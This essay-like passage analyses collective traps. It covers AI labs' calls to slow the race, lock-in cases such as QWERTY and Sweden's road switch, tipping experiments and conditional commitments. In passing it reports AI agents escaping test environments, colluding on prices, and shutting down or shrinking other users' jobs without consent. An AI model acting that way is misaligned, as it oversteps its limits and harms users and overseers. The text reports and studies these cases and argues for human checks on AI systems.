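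Sceptics can point to plenty of evidence. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman named no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused the company of racing towards AI that can build itself.

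However, a company's position in the race is weak evidence of its motives. Critics have also suggested that the July statement came from leading companies that had fallen behind and wanted to change the rules, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). If we distrust calls for restraint both from companies that are ahead and from companies that are behind, no company could make a credible one.

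The leaders' explanations include both of Richardson's motives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, which is a reaction to rivals. He also argues that a leading company has more influence over others' safety practices, and that AI will bring great benefits. These are reasons to build AI, and to be ahead, even if no rival were a threat. Altman and Brockman's statement for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, likewise credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

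So neither company is asking for the equivalent of disarmament. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". We should compare the present race with a slower one that has outside checks, which a company could sincerely want while opposing a halt.

The game may also be changing. Roussel and colleagues argue that, as experts and the public grow more concerned, a moratorium on superintelligence may be closer to states' own interests than people assume. If company leaders have become more afraid, a race that began as a prisoner's dilemma or even a deadlock could now be an assurance game, with no visible change in how hard they compete.

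### What surveys have and haven't asked

No published survey appears to have asked AI companies or their staff which limits they would accept if their rivals accepted them too. The July statement comes closest, but it gives the views of only those who chose to sign it.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about how to govern it, so a shared fear does not necessarily mean that researchers prefer the same joint alternative.

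The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of American national security professionals. Sixty-one percent already put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for US leadership in AI. Taken literally, their answers suggest that many of them might favour holding back even if the US did so alone, which would fit none of the three games in the table. But the published results don't include what respondents assumed China would do, so we can't tell which game they thought they were in.

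*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a better survey, which would ask lab employees whether there is any version of a conditional pledge to stop work that they would sign publicly. This would measure the collective comparison more directly than questions about risk. To test for a perceptual dilemma, the survey should also ask employees what they think staff at rival labs, including labs in China, would sign.

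### Acts that would separate regret from cheap talk

Some companies have already gone beyond statements and made sacrifices. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources into safety in August. In September, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman say that this second pause came "at a real competitive cost". According to 罗 (2026) in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, Altman also put off selling shares to the public in 2026 because of unfinished safety work.

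Both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments, so a company that cared only about winning might also have stopped to avoid a worse accident. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in this position gives up less by pausing training, just as the Soviet Union gave up less by scrapping tanks it struggled to afford. The pauses are still better evidence than the endorsements, but to judge them, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI stopped, for how long, and what it did with the computers this freed.

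Disclosure can also put a company at a disadvantage. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that the company's perplexity scores show competitors where it stands. Kaplan described Anthropic's release as "responding in kind". This is a small example of one company reacting to another's restraint, although it concerned secrecy rather than speed. A company that is ahead might also enjoy publishing its scores.

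Giving outside evaluators employee-like access makes a company's other promises easier to check. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to it. Its value depends on what evaluators may publish. Under the terms the companies announced in October and November, Anthropic can't veto reports by staff of the evaluation group METR but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Access alone doesn't slow a company down, so one that wants to lead could accept it to win customers' trust.

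| Act | Why a company that wants to lead might still do it |
|---|---|
| Endorse a slower pace | It costs almost nothing |
| Publish perplexity or loss figures | They may advertise its lead |
| Admit outside evaluators | Customers and governments may trust it more |
| Pause training after an incident | It avoids a worse accident and frees computing power |
| Accept a binding limit on its next model if rivals do too | It expects a rival to refuse |

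The last act would be the most informative. Suppose a company signs a contract to stop at a set capability level for as long as its main rivals do, with evaluators checking compliance and a large penalty for cheating. As with the fishers' treaty, a company that regrets the race risks little by signing, while one that wants to lead would give up its chance to do so.

A company could still bluff by signing if it was sure that another company would refuse. Bluffing becomes riskier with each signature, so the last company to sign gives the strongest evidence of its preferences. A company might also refuse for legal reasons. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

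The kind of limit a leader accepts also matters. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival. A cap that stops the leader for six months lets the rival catch up. A speed limit that halves everyone's pace leaves the leader just as far ahead in capability, and the rival then needs a year to reach the leader's present level. A leader who accepts a cap on its own next model therefore gives better evidence about its preferences than one who accepts a general speed limit.

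Altman and Brockman propose caps, while Amodei's plan includes limits on the rate of progress. This doesn't show that OpenAI is more sincere, because it hasn't said where the first cap should be. A cap on perplexity might also be a smaller sacrifice than it seems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight models whose perplexity stayed the same improved about 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models. If this holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies that are good at reinforcement learning would give up the least. Kaplan's objection to the measure is therefore reasonable, and not a sign that Anthropic is looking for an excuse.

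Even if Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted a cap that hurt them, this wouldn't make the race a trap for every developer. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, opposed the July statement, arguing that predictions of doom and centralised control were more dangerous. Meta's chief scientist, however, signed it. To judge the whole race, we would have to consider companies that may want to keep racing and establish whose preferences count as each company's.

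## Judging technological and social lock-in

People can be stuck with a keyboard layout or a file format that nobody defends, simply because everyone else uses it. They don't have rivals to fear, as states and companies in an arms race do. This kind of lock-in is hard to judge, since a standard that everyone likes also lasts because everyone else uses it.

### How chance can fix a standard

A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more useful to each person as more people adopt it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and drivers don't care which side of the road they use. At first they drive on both sides. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else joins it. A small early event, such as a dog running into the road, could determine which side that is. Economists call a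 process path dependent when early events can shape its outcome in this way.

In Arthur's model, people choose between technologies A and B one at a time, in random order, and keep what they choose. Suppose that when the two are equally popular, half of the people value A at 6 more than B, and the other half value B at 3 more than A. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for the next person.

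At first, everyone picks their own favourite, so one technology's lead over the other rises and falls like a running score of coin tosses. But if A gets more than 30 adopters ahead, its popularity outweighs the preference of B's supporters, and they choose A too. If B gets more than 60 ahead, A's supporters choose B. Eventually one of these happens, and from then on everyone chooses the same technology. B wins about one time in three, although people would be 1.5 better off on average if everyone used A. When B wins, it still isn't a trap for the whole group, because half of them prefer it.

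A system that saw only which technology won would learn very little about people's preferences, since the last million adopters would have chosen the winner whatever their tastes. People who chose while neither technology was far ahead followed their own tastes. If the system has dated records, it should give the early ones more weight, while allowing that early adopters may be unusual.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the theory, adds that standard taxes and subsidies can't easily change such an outcome. The winner's lead keeps growing, so a subsidy that would have been large enough at the start soon becomes too small. Turning down a modest payment to switch is therefore poor evidence that people like what they have.

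### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) reports that the printer Christopher Sholes arrived at most of the layout by trial and error, while trying to stop the metal typebars of an early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs with no typebars to jam soon appeared.

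In David's account, QWERTY won because touch typing developed on it in the late 1880s. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout most employers had. Manufacturers could also change their layouts much more cheaply than typists could learn new ones, so makers of other machines began to offer QWERTY too. David concludes that the industry had settled on "the wrong system".

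To support this, David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s with August Dvorak's rival layout, in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that Dvorak's layout is better. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that Dvorak, then a naval officer, conducted and wrote up a 1944 Navy study himself, and stood to earn licence fees if the layout caught on. A government test in 1956 found no case for switching, though it included only 20 typists.

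Three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite estimate that Dvorak's layout is about 2 to 6 percent faster than QWERTY. Suppose it is 5 percent faster and takes 100 hours to learn. Someone who types for two hours a day would save about six minutes a day and need about four years of working days to recover the time spent learning. That might be worthwhile for a young typist, but it is much longer than ten days.

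Galbraith and Kay also defend the original design. On an early QWERTY machine, letters with neighbouring typebars would follow one another only 146 times in the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was therefore a good choice for the machines of the 1870s, but this is no reason to keep it on a computer, which has no typebars.

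Computer users can now change their keyboard layout for free, but very few do. Galbraith and Kay take this as evidence against lock-in. It is good evidence against a collective trap, because someone who changes layout at home no longer needs an employer or a manufacturer to change too. The main remaining obstacle is relearning, which would be just as hard if everyone did it together. The low rate of switching is weaker evidence that people have compared the layouts and prefer QWERTY, since many may never have heard of the others.

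### Whether a better standard is within reach

"Path dependence" can mean several things, with different implications for endorsement. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees, which they illustrate with the contest between two video formats, VHS and Beta:

- *First degree:* an early choice is costly to undo but did no harm. This would be the case if VHS won by luck and the two formats were equally good.
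- *Second degree:* the choice turned out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- *Third degree:* people know, or knew, of a better alternative that they could feasibly reach, but they don't take it.

Only the third degree involves an error that people could put right, which Liebowitz and Margolis call remediable. Under the economist Oliver Williamson's similar remediability test, a state is inefficient only if people can reach a better one at a net gain. The cost of organising the change counts, like the cost of the fishers' patrol, so video owners should keep the old format if agreeing on a switch would cost more than the better format is worth.

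The test needs two adjustments before we can use it to identify traps. Liebowitz and Margolis's third degree includes past missed opportunities, but these aren't traps today if switching is no longer worthwhile. If some people would lose from the switch, the standard is a trap for the whole group only if compensating them is feasible, as with TikTok.

Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that third-degree cases are common. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B is better for everyone if more than 30 people adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if people know this and expect more than 30 adopters, everyone choosing B is an equilibrium. This is true, but good information doesn't guarantee the better outcome. Everyone choosing A is also an equilibrium, because anyone who chose B alone would get only 4.

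Their second argument is more convincing. Whoever owns the better standard can pay people to adopt it early and recover the money from later users. In Arthur's example, each user's payoff depends on how many people adopted earlier. With 100 expected users, the owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on early adopters, and the owner of B up to 2,090. If a well-funded owner has tried this and failed, the alternative may not be worth much. But nobody owns a spelling system or a side of the road, so the lack of such an attempt in those cases is little evidence against the alternatives.

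An early lead doesn't always last, either. Sony's Beta had a near-monopoly in the United States for almost two years. VHS machines, which could record for longer, arrived in 1977 and outsold it within months.

### Counting the cost of a switch

Suppose a large group uses an old standard that pays each person 1 + 2 × the share of people using it. A new standard pays 2 + 2 × its own share, and anyone who switches pays a one-off cost. The verdict depends on that cost:

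| | Switching costs 0.5 | Switching costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 3 | 3 |
| One person switches alone | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Everyone switches | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Share that must move before switching pays | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Verdict on the old standard | Trap | Endorsed |

To find the share in the fourth row, let s be the proportion who have already switched. Staying gives a payoff of 1 + 2(1 − s), or 3 − 2s. Switching, at a cost of 0.5, gives 2 + 2s − 0.5, or 1.5 + 2s. Switching is better once s is above 0.375.

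In the second column, a rush to the new standard can leave everyone worse off. If a campaign or subsidy gets more than 62.5 percent of people to move, the rest will follow in their own interest, and everyone will end up with 2.5 instead of 3, not counting any subsidy. People would have voted against the new standard, but a system that observed the switch might infer that they had wanted it all along.

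The payoffs and the cost have to be compared over the same period. If the payoffs in this example are yearly and the 1.5 is a one-time cost, a joint switch gains each person 1 a year and makes up for the cost in a year and a half. People who expect to use the standard for many years may therefore want to switch even if people who will retire soon don't.

Newcomers have nothing to unlearn, so they would get 4 if everyone used the new standard and 3 if everyone used the old one. They will still adopt the old one, because using the new one alone would get them only 2. A system should therefore not treat a steady stream of new users as evidence that they prefer the old standard.

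### Sweden changes sides

Sweden drove on the left, while its land neighbours, Norway and Finland, drove on the right. In 1955, about 83 percent of voters rejected switching to the right, but Sweden switched anyway in 1967.

We can't infer which side of the road Swedes preferred from the fact that they drove on the left before 1967, since anyone who drove on the right alone would have crashed. The 1955 referendum, in which 83 percent voted to stay on the left, is much better evidence because people were voting on whether everyone should switch together. Some of the 83 percent may have preferred the left in itself, while others may have thought the right was better but not worth the cost and danger of switching. Both groups endorsed the existing rule as things stood.

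However, the vote excluded foreign drivers and children, who would live with the result longest. It also became a less reliable guide to preferences over time. Growing traffic across the borders would have made driving on the right more attractive, while new cars and roads would have made switching more expensive. By 1966, a system that still relied on the 1955 vote would have been using preferences that people expressed under different conditions.

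The change in 1967 is evidence of what the government wanted, but it doesn't show that the voters had changed their minds or that they had been wrong in 1955.

The fact that Swedes have kept to the right ever since doesn't show that the change was worthwhile either, because each driver has reason to keep right as long as the others do. Even a later vote to stay on the right wouldn't prove it. In the second column of the table, people who use the old standard get 3 by keeping it and 2.5 by switching, so they vote to keep it. If someone makes them switch anyway, they can't recover the 1.5 they lost by switching. They now get 4 by staying with the new standard and only 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 by going back, so they vote to keep the new one, even though their tastes haven't changed. It would be better to ask whether, knowing what they know now, they would choose to go through the switch again.

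### Experiments on tipping

A minority can sometimes move a whole group to a new norm without a government's help. *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied when this happens. The experiment had 1,020 participants in 54 societies, nearly all with 20 members. In each round, everyone met a random partner, and both chose blue or green. If they chose different colours, each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the society who had chosen the other colour.

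At the start, blue paid everyone more than green did. In each later round, green began to pay more for some people, until nearly everyone would have gained if the whole society had switched to green. Andreoni and colleagues told participants how this process worked, so mistaken beliefs about other people's tastes could not explain why a society stayed with blue.

Let b be the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and p the largest possible penalty. Someone who doesn't expect to influence anyone else should switch once this share of the society has switched:

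0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

The threshold is 43 percent if the gain is 14 percent of the penalty, and 30 percent if the gain is 40 percent of the penalty. People who think that their own move will speed up the change are willing to go earlier. In simulations, there were enough of them to start a change when the threshold was below about 35 percent, but rarely when it was higher. So 35 percent is roughly the highest threshold that a simulated society was likely to reach unaided, not a share of people that can overturn any convention.

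The researchers give the results in VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*:

| Condition | Threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from change, or smaller penalty | 30% or 23% | 11 of 12 |
| Public information about preferences, or a poll | 43% | 10 of 12 |
| Participants set the penalties | Varied | 1 of 6 |

In the baseline societies, the share of people choosing green never rose above 20 percent. A system watching them would have inferred that at least four in five people liked blue, even though nearly all of them preferred green by the end.

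Public information and polls worked without changing anyone's payoffs, which suggests the societies had mainly lacked a shared expectation that others would switch. If a real convention collapses soon after a poll shows that most people dislike it, they probably hadn't endorsed it. This inference is weaker when switching is difficult, since people may then join a change they would have voted against.

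When participants could choose how heavily to penalise others, those who still preferred blue set high penalties to protect it. People who preferred green then did the same, to avoid losses during a messy transition. Penalties are therefore less reliable evidence of what people want here than on a commons, where users who pay to fine one another for overfishing probably want the lake full of fish. In a coordination game, people may punish nonconformists to keep order while wishing that everyone would switch to something else.

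The experiment used small sums of money and preferences that the researchers assigned, so its thresholds may not apply to marriage customs or software. Its conclusion that a convention can outlast nearly everyone's support for it applies more widely, because the incentives that sustain such a convention are common.

### When people come to like what they have

Outside the laboratory, living with a convention can change what people want. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such adaptive preferences using the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If people came to like a standard because they were stuck with it, we need to decide whether liking it counts as endorsing it.

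First, we should check whether their tastes have changed or only their behaviour. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) simulated 24 learning agents that grew berries in five colours. Each agent got a reward of 2 for eating its favourite colour and 1 for any other, but berries grew back faster when more of them were the same colour. The agents learned to favour a common colour, even when this meant working against their own favourite. Their tastes were fixed, so only their behaviour had adapted. In people, we can tell the two apart by looking at what they choose when they don't need to match anyone, though habit may take a while to wear off.

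We should also avoid counting the same thing twice. A typist who likes QWERTY after 20 years of practice may like it only because they type faster on it. If we have already counted the effort of learning another layout, we shouldn't count the typist's liking as a separate reason to keep QWERTY.

Some changes in taste are real, however, and can reverse the verdict. Suppose switching costs 0.5, and years of use make people value the standard they are used to by an extra 1.5. Before they got used to the old standard, they would have valued staying at 3 and a joint switch at 3.5. Now they value staying at 4.5 and switching still at 3.5. If they switched and got used to the new standard, they would value it at 5 after subtracting the switching cost, and the old one at only 3. Switching is therefore better by both their earlier and later tastes, and worse only by their present ones.

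One reason to judge a state by people's present tastes is that those people are the ones who would have to change. All tastes have a history, including tastes in food and music, and we don't usually dismiss them for that reason. But if present tastes always decide the question, any state can come to count as endorsed just by lasting long enough to shape them. On a lake where custom has always kept women off the boats, a fisher's daughter may sincerely say she has no wish to fish. Her answer is weak evidence that she would have chosen the custom, since she may have learned not to want what she couldn't have.

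Earlier tastes have a problem too, because nobody holds them any more. Newcomers are often a better guide, because they haven't yet adapted to the standard and will have to live with it. People who have used both standards long enough to get used to each are also informative. If they still want the old one back, that preference should count in full, however it began. If people lose interest in an alternative while it is out of reach but want it again as soon as someone offers it, their contentment with the current standard was probably resignation, and we should give it much less weight.

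## Deciding what to do about a suspected trap

People's answers, their history and their reactions to change are evidence for or against a trap, but they are rarely conclusive. A system that is still unsure can preserve the present state, move people to the state it estimates they would prefer, or ask them first. The best choice depends on how likely the trap is and how much people could gain or lose.

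### Preserve, change or ask

Suppose a system knows that it is dealing with one of the two lakes that look alike from the shore, but not which one. Moving everyone from high to low effort gains each fisher 7 on the original lake and costs each fisher 11 on the invaded lake. If p is the probability that the lake is a trap, the expected gain from imposing the change is

7p − 11(1 − p) = 18p − 11

This is positive only if p is above 11/18, or about 0.61. More generally, if people would gain G by leaving a trap and lose L by leaving an endorsed state, the threshold is L / (G + L). The expected results for each fisher, compared with leaving the lake alone, are:

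| Probability of a trap | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the present state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change without asking | −7.4 | −2 | 5.2 |
| Ask, get a fully reliable answer, then act on it | 1.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |

At 50 percent, preserving the lake is better than changing it without asking, but a reliable answer would be worth up to 3.5 per fisher, so the system should ask when it can do so for less than that. At 90 percent, the answer adds only 1.1, because the system would usually have made the same decision without it.

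Real answers are less reliable. If the starting probability of a trap is 50 percent, a survey that gives the right verdict 80 percent of the time on either lake is worth 1.7 per fisher. A survey that is right only 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because the system would preserve the lake whatever the survey found. Even a verdict of "trap" would raise the probability only to 60 percent, just short of the threshold.

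The threshold is much lower for a change that people can undo. Suppose the decision covers ten seasons, and fishers on the invaded lake would notice their loss and go back to hard fishing after one season. The change then gains 70 on the original lake and loses 11 on the invaded one, so its expected gain is positive if the probability of a trap is above 11/81, or about 14 percent. This is a good argument for short trials, though fishers who bear the risk of a trial should still have a say in it. The argument doesn't apply to a new standard that is hard to leave.

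All these figures assume that the system's estimates of the stakes are correct. If the true loss on the invaded lake is 63, higher than the system estimated, the threshold for a permanent change rises from 61 to 90 percent. The fishers probably have better information about such losses than the system does, which is another reason to ask them.

### Offers that depend on what others do

Helping people coordinate is safer than imposing an outcome, because people who endorse the present state can decline the help. For example, the system could offer the fishers an agreement to fish lightly that, like the treaty discussed earlier, takes effect only if all ten sign. If those on the original lake would sign and those on the invaded lake would refuse, the expected gain per fisher is 7p minus the cost of organising the offer, where p is the probability of a trap. At a cost of 0.5 per fisher, the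 offer is worth making if p is above about 7 percent.

Each person's voluntary acceptance isn't enough. Fishers on the invaded lake would also accept the regulator's subsidy for low effort, which leaves them all worse off, because each fisher decides only whether to change alone. Under the agreement, they decide whether everyone should change.

Such an agreement is a conditional commitment. It works as follows:

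1. The organiser writes down what each person would do, for how long, who would check, and what the penalty would be for breaking the promise.
2. The organiser sets a deadline and the number of signatures needed.
3. People decide whether to sign. Those who have signed carry on as before until enough others join them.
4. If too few people sign by the deadline, the promises lapse.
5. If enough people sign, the promises take effect for all of them at once, and the checks begin.

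An assurance contract applies the same idea to money. Suppose the fishers need a patrol costing 40. Each pays 4 to a third party, who hires the patrol if 40 arrives by the deadline and otherwise returns the money. No fisher risks paying for a patrol that never appears. Crowdfunding sites that charge backers only when a project reaches its target work the same way.

These offers can still fail. If a fisher on the original lake expects two others to refuse, signing makes no difference, so the fisher may not bother. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails. With a bonus of 0.5, each fisher on that lake does better by signing, no matter what the others do.

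The bonus also makes signatures weaker evidence of what people want. On the invaded lake, a fisher who is confident that somebody else will refuse can sign just to collect the 0.5. If all ten gamble this way, sometimes they will all sign and the unwanted agreement will take effect. In the equilibrium where each fisher signs with the same probability, that probability is about 71 percent, so this happens about 3 percent of the time.

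The number of signatures required also matters. Requiring all ten lets a single fisher block the agreement or demand a payment for joining. If eight are enough, the signers get 8 each, but the two who stay out and fish hard get 11, so everyone would like to be one of the two.

Tests with AI agents suggest that conditional arrangements can work well when the payoffs are clear. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six language models play four social dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 when they played each game once with no help. The researchers then added different arrangements:

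| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| Players see their new partners' past games, including whom those partners played | 0.23 |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 0.59 |
| A mediator acts for players who delegate to it, depending on who else has delegated | 0.70 |
| Players sign contracts to pay one another for particular actions | 0.80 |

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators and contracts can support any outcome that everyone prefers to an existing equilibrium. They also point out that everyone defecting is still an equilibrium, as with the fishers who don't bother to sign.

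Contracts were not best for every model. In a coordination game, the two weakest models reached the better outcome with the other arrangements but not with contracts, perhaps because contracts were too complicated for them. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, also found that contracts helped AI agents cooperate more than ordinary trading did, in a game that combines bargaining with finding a route. But these agents knew their own payoffs and had no doubt that the contracts would hold, while fishers may be unsure of both.

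### When escape harms outsiders

Competing firms can be trapped in low prices that their customers want to keep. Suppose a town has two bakeries, and each can charge $3 or $4 for a loaf that costs $2 to make. The town buys 100 loaves a day at $3 and 80 at $4. The cheaper bakery gets all the customers, and they split evenly if the prices match. The daily profits are:

| | Other bakery charges $3 | Other bakery charges $4 |
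|---|---|---|
| Charge $3 | $50 | $100 |
| Charge $4 | $0 | $80 |

Each bakery does better by charging $3 whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both charged $4. The bakers are in a trap by every test so far. They would say in a survey that they wanted a joint change, and they would gladly sign a conditional commitment to make one, but that agreement would be a cartel.

AI agents may find such agreements without anyone's help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion among agents in its experiments. According to a Chinese account of the research, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), agents can settle on collusive prices through public signals alone. AI agents that get better at escaping traps could therefore become more dangerous to everyone outside their group.

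Once the customers are included, the low prices are a trap for the bakers but not for the town. If both bakeries charged $4, customers would lose about $90 a day: $1 on each of the 80 loaves they still bought, and about $10 in total from the 20 they gave up.

However, almost every state benefits someone. The depleted lake benefits the dealer who sells fuel to the boats, and arms races benefit weapons makers. If every beneficiary has a veto, almost no shared state will count as a trap.

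Compensation can sometimes separate these cases. Suppose light fishing would cost the fuel dealer 20 a season. The ten fishers gain 70 between them, so they could each pay the dealer 2 and still be 5 better off. The bakers gain only $60 a day from higher prices, which would not cover the customers' $90 loss. If the fishers actually pay the dealer, everybody gains and the old state was a trap even with the dealer included, but if they don't pay, the dealer loses.

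Compensation doesn't settle which losses count. A burglar loses when the residents of a street agree to fit better locks, but they owe the burglar nothing. People with little money may be unable to offer much to stop a change that would hurt them badly. A system can estimate who would lose and by how much, but whether they have a right to what they would lose is a moral or legal question. In most countries, competition law already settles that question for the bakers by banning price agreements.

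Before offering to help, a system should find out who else the joint change would affect and ask them about it too. If it can't reach them, it should be more cautious about changes that shift burdens onto them, such as a price rise, than about changes that mostly stop the members from harming one another.

### The licence to override people

A system that declares traps freely can justify overriding almost anyone. Behaviour in a one-shot game can never rule out a trap, so the system can always find payoffs under which people secretly want its plan. It can also explain away their objections by claiming that the fishers keep fishing because they are stuck, and praise the present state because they are hiding their real views or have grown used to it. Each explanation is sometimes correct, but a system that always has one available can't discover that it is wrong.

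Even a good test can produce many false alarms. Suppose a system examines 1,000 shared states, of which 100 are traps, and its test is right 90 percent of the time. It correctly flags 90 traps and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 endorsed states, so half of its alarms are false. If the stakes are the same as on the two lakes, imposing a change in all 180 flagged cases would leave people worse off by 2 each on average. Making a conditional offer instead would avoid most of this harm, because people who endorsed their state could refuse.

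Doing nothing can also harm people. If the fishers are trapped, a system that keeps their lake as it is leaves each of them 7 a season worse off and helps whoever profits from the depletion. This is a fair objection to permanent inaction but a weak argument for imposing a change, because the system can usually ask people or offer to help them coordinate instead.

Some traps need coercion, such as a fine to stop the fishers on the original lake from breaking their promises. But the fishers can choose the fine and the monitor themselves, and evidence from commons suggests that rules people choose often work better than rules imposed from outside. An emergency may leave no time for this, for example if the fish would die out before the fishers could meet. A temporary limit might then be justified, provided someone with recognised authority imposes it and the fishers can later end it.

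A system should state in advance what evidence would show that a suspected trap isn't one. For the lake, that evidence might be a secret ballot in which most fishers reject a limit after giving it a fair trial. If the ballot goes that way, the system should accept the result instead of looking for a new reason to distrust it. Someone outside the system should also be able to check its reasoning and stop it. The time, effort and money these safeguards take count towards the total needed to escape the trap.

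### Negotiated norms instead of inferred preferences

Some researchers think that estimating what people want is the wrong basis for an AI system's decisions in the first place. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise four assumptions that they call "preferentist":

- People act roughly as if they were maximising a reward function.
- A rational agent maximises expected reward.
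- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

They reply that people build their preferences from reasons and values, which they may be unable to reduce to a single number. A fisher may value both a good income and a daughter's freedom to join the crew without having a fixed rate of exchange between them. Preferences also change over time and depend on context. The theory of expected reward has no standard for which preferences are acceptable, so it gives no reason why a baker's wish for a cartel should count for less than a customer's wish for cheap bread.

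Adding preferences together creates further problems. If a system changes the lake whenever the total reported gain is positive, the fuel dealer has an incentive to report a loss of 100 instead of 20. Tan and colleagues argue that combining preferences also mixes up what people want overall with what they think a particular rule should be. Someone who would profit from an exception to a fishing limit may still think the limit should have no exceptions.

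Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiates and agrees on. They imagine many systems with different standards instead of one that serves humanity's combined preferences. At the lake, the fishers, their families and the fuel dealer might agree that the harbour's AI assistant should publish fish counts, carry proposals between crews and report broken limits, but never set a limit itself. An assistant that followed these rules could misjudge whether the fishers liked an empty lake and still not do much damage.

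This answers the question of authority well. An agreed role can give a system the right to act on its estimate of what people want, which the estimate doesn't do by itself.

But norms can be traps too. If the assistant's role is to uphold local custom, it may help keep women off the boats even though most fishers privately want the custom to end. Negotiations can also leave out the people who most need a change, such as daughters who have no seat at the fishers' meeting. And a group may be unable to negotiate for the same reasons it is trapped. Negotiators therefore need evidence about preferences. They could use the methods for detecting traps to decide what to discuss, without letting an AI system act on the results alone.

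### How assistants can make a group worse off

AI assistants may also create the kind of shared state that nobody wants. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared groups in which each user had a separate agent with groups in which a single agent served everyone. They tested up to five leading models in 77 simulated scenarios, in which users competed for a limited resource but could often compromise. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the results included:

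| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, able to talk |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a project (share of the best possible value) | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic appointments, with patients' details spread over several calls (success rate) | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, users shared a food order or a booking, and one of them made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent met the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

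The causes varied. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen users, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents running some other models shut down or shrank their neighbours' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. In the food and booking tasks, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the request was in its context only about half to two thirds of the time.

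These outcomes are bad for the group, but Paliskara and colleagues don't show that they are collective traps. Many agents, acting alone, could probably have done better for their users just by reading their messages or starting work. Software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs, while running them again rescued 46 percent. At the clinic, better instructions raised the separate agents' success rate from 71 to 95 percent, above the single agent's 84 percent.

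The users might still face a trap when they choose their assistants. If everyone else has a personal agent, a user without one may get less of the shared budget, even if all of them would be better off sharing a single agent. The study didn't let users choose, so its results don't show whether this happens.

Either way, the results make poor evidence of what users want. In the code queue, the scenarios gave some changes a higher value than others. When two changes went through, the single agent put the more valuable one first in at least 97 percent of cases, while the separate agents did so in only 19 to 49 percent, less often than chance. A system that inferred users' priorities from the separate agents' finished queue would tend to get them backwards.

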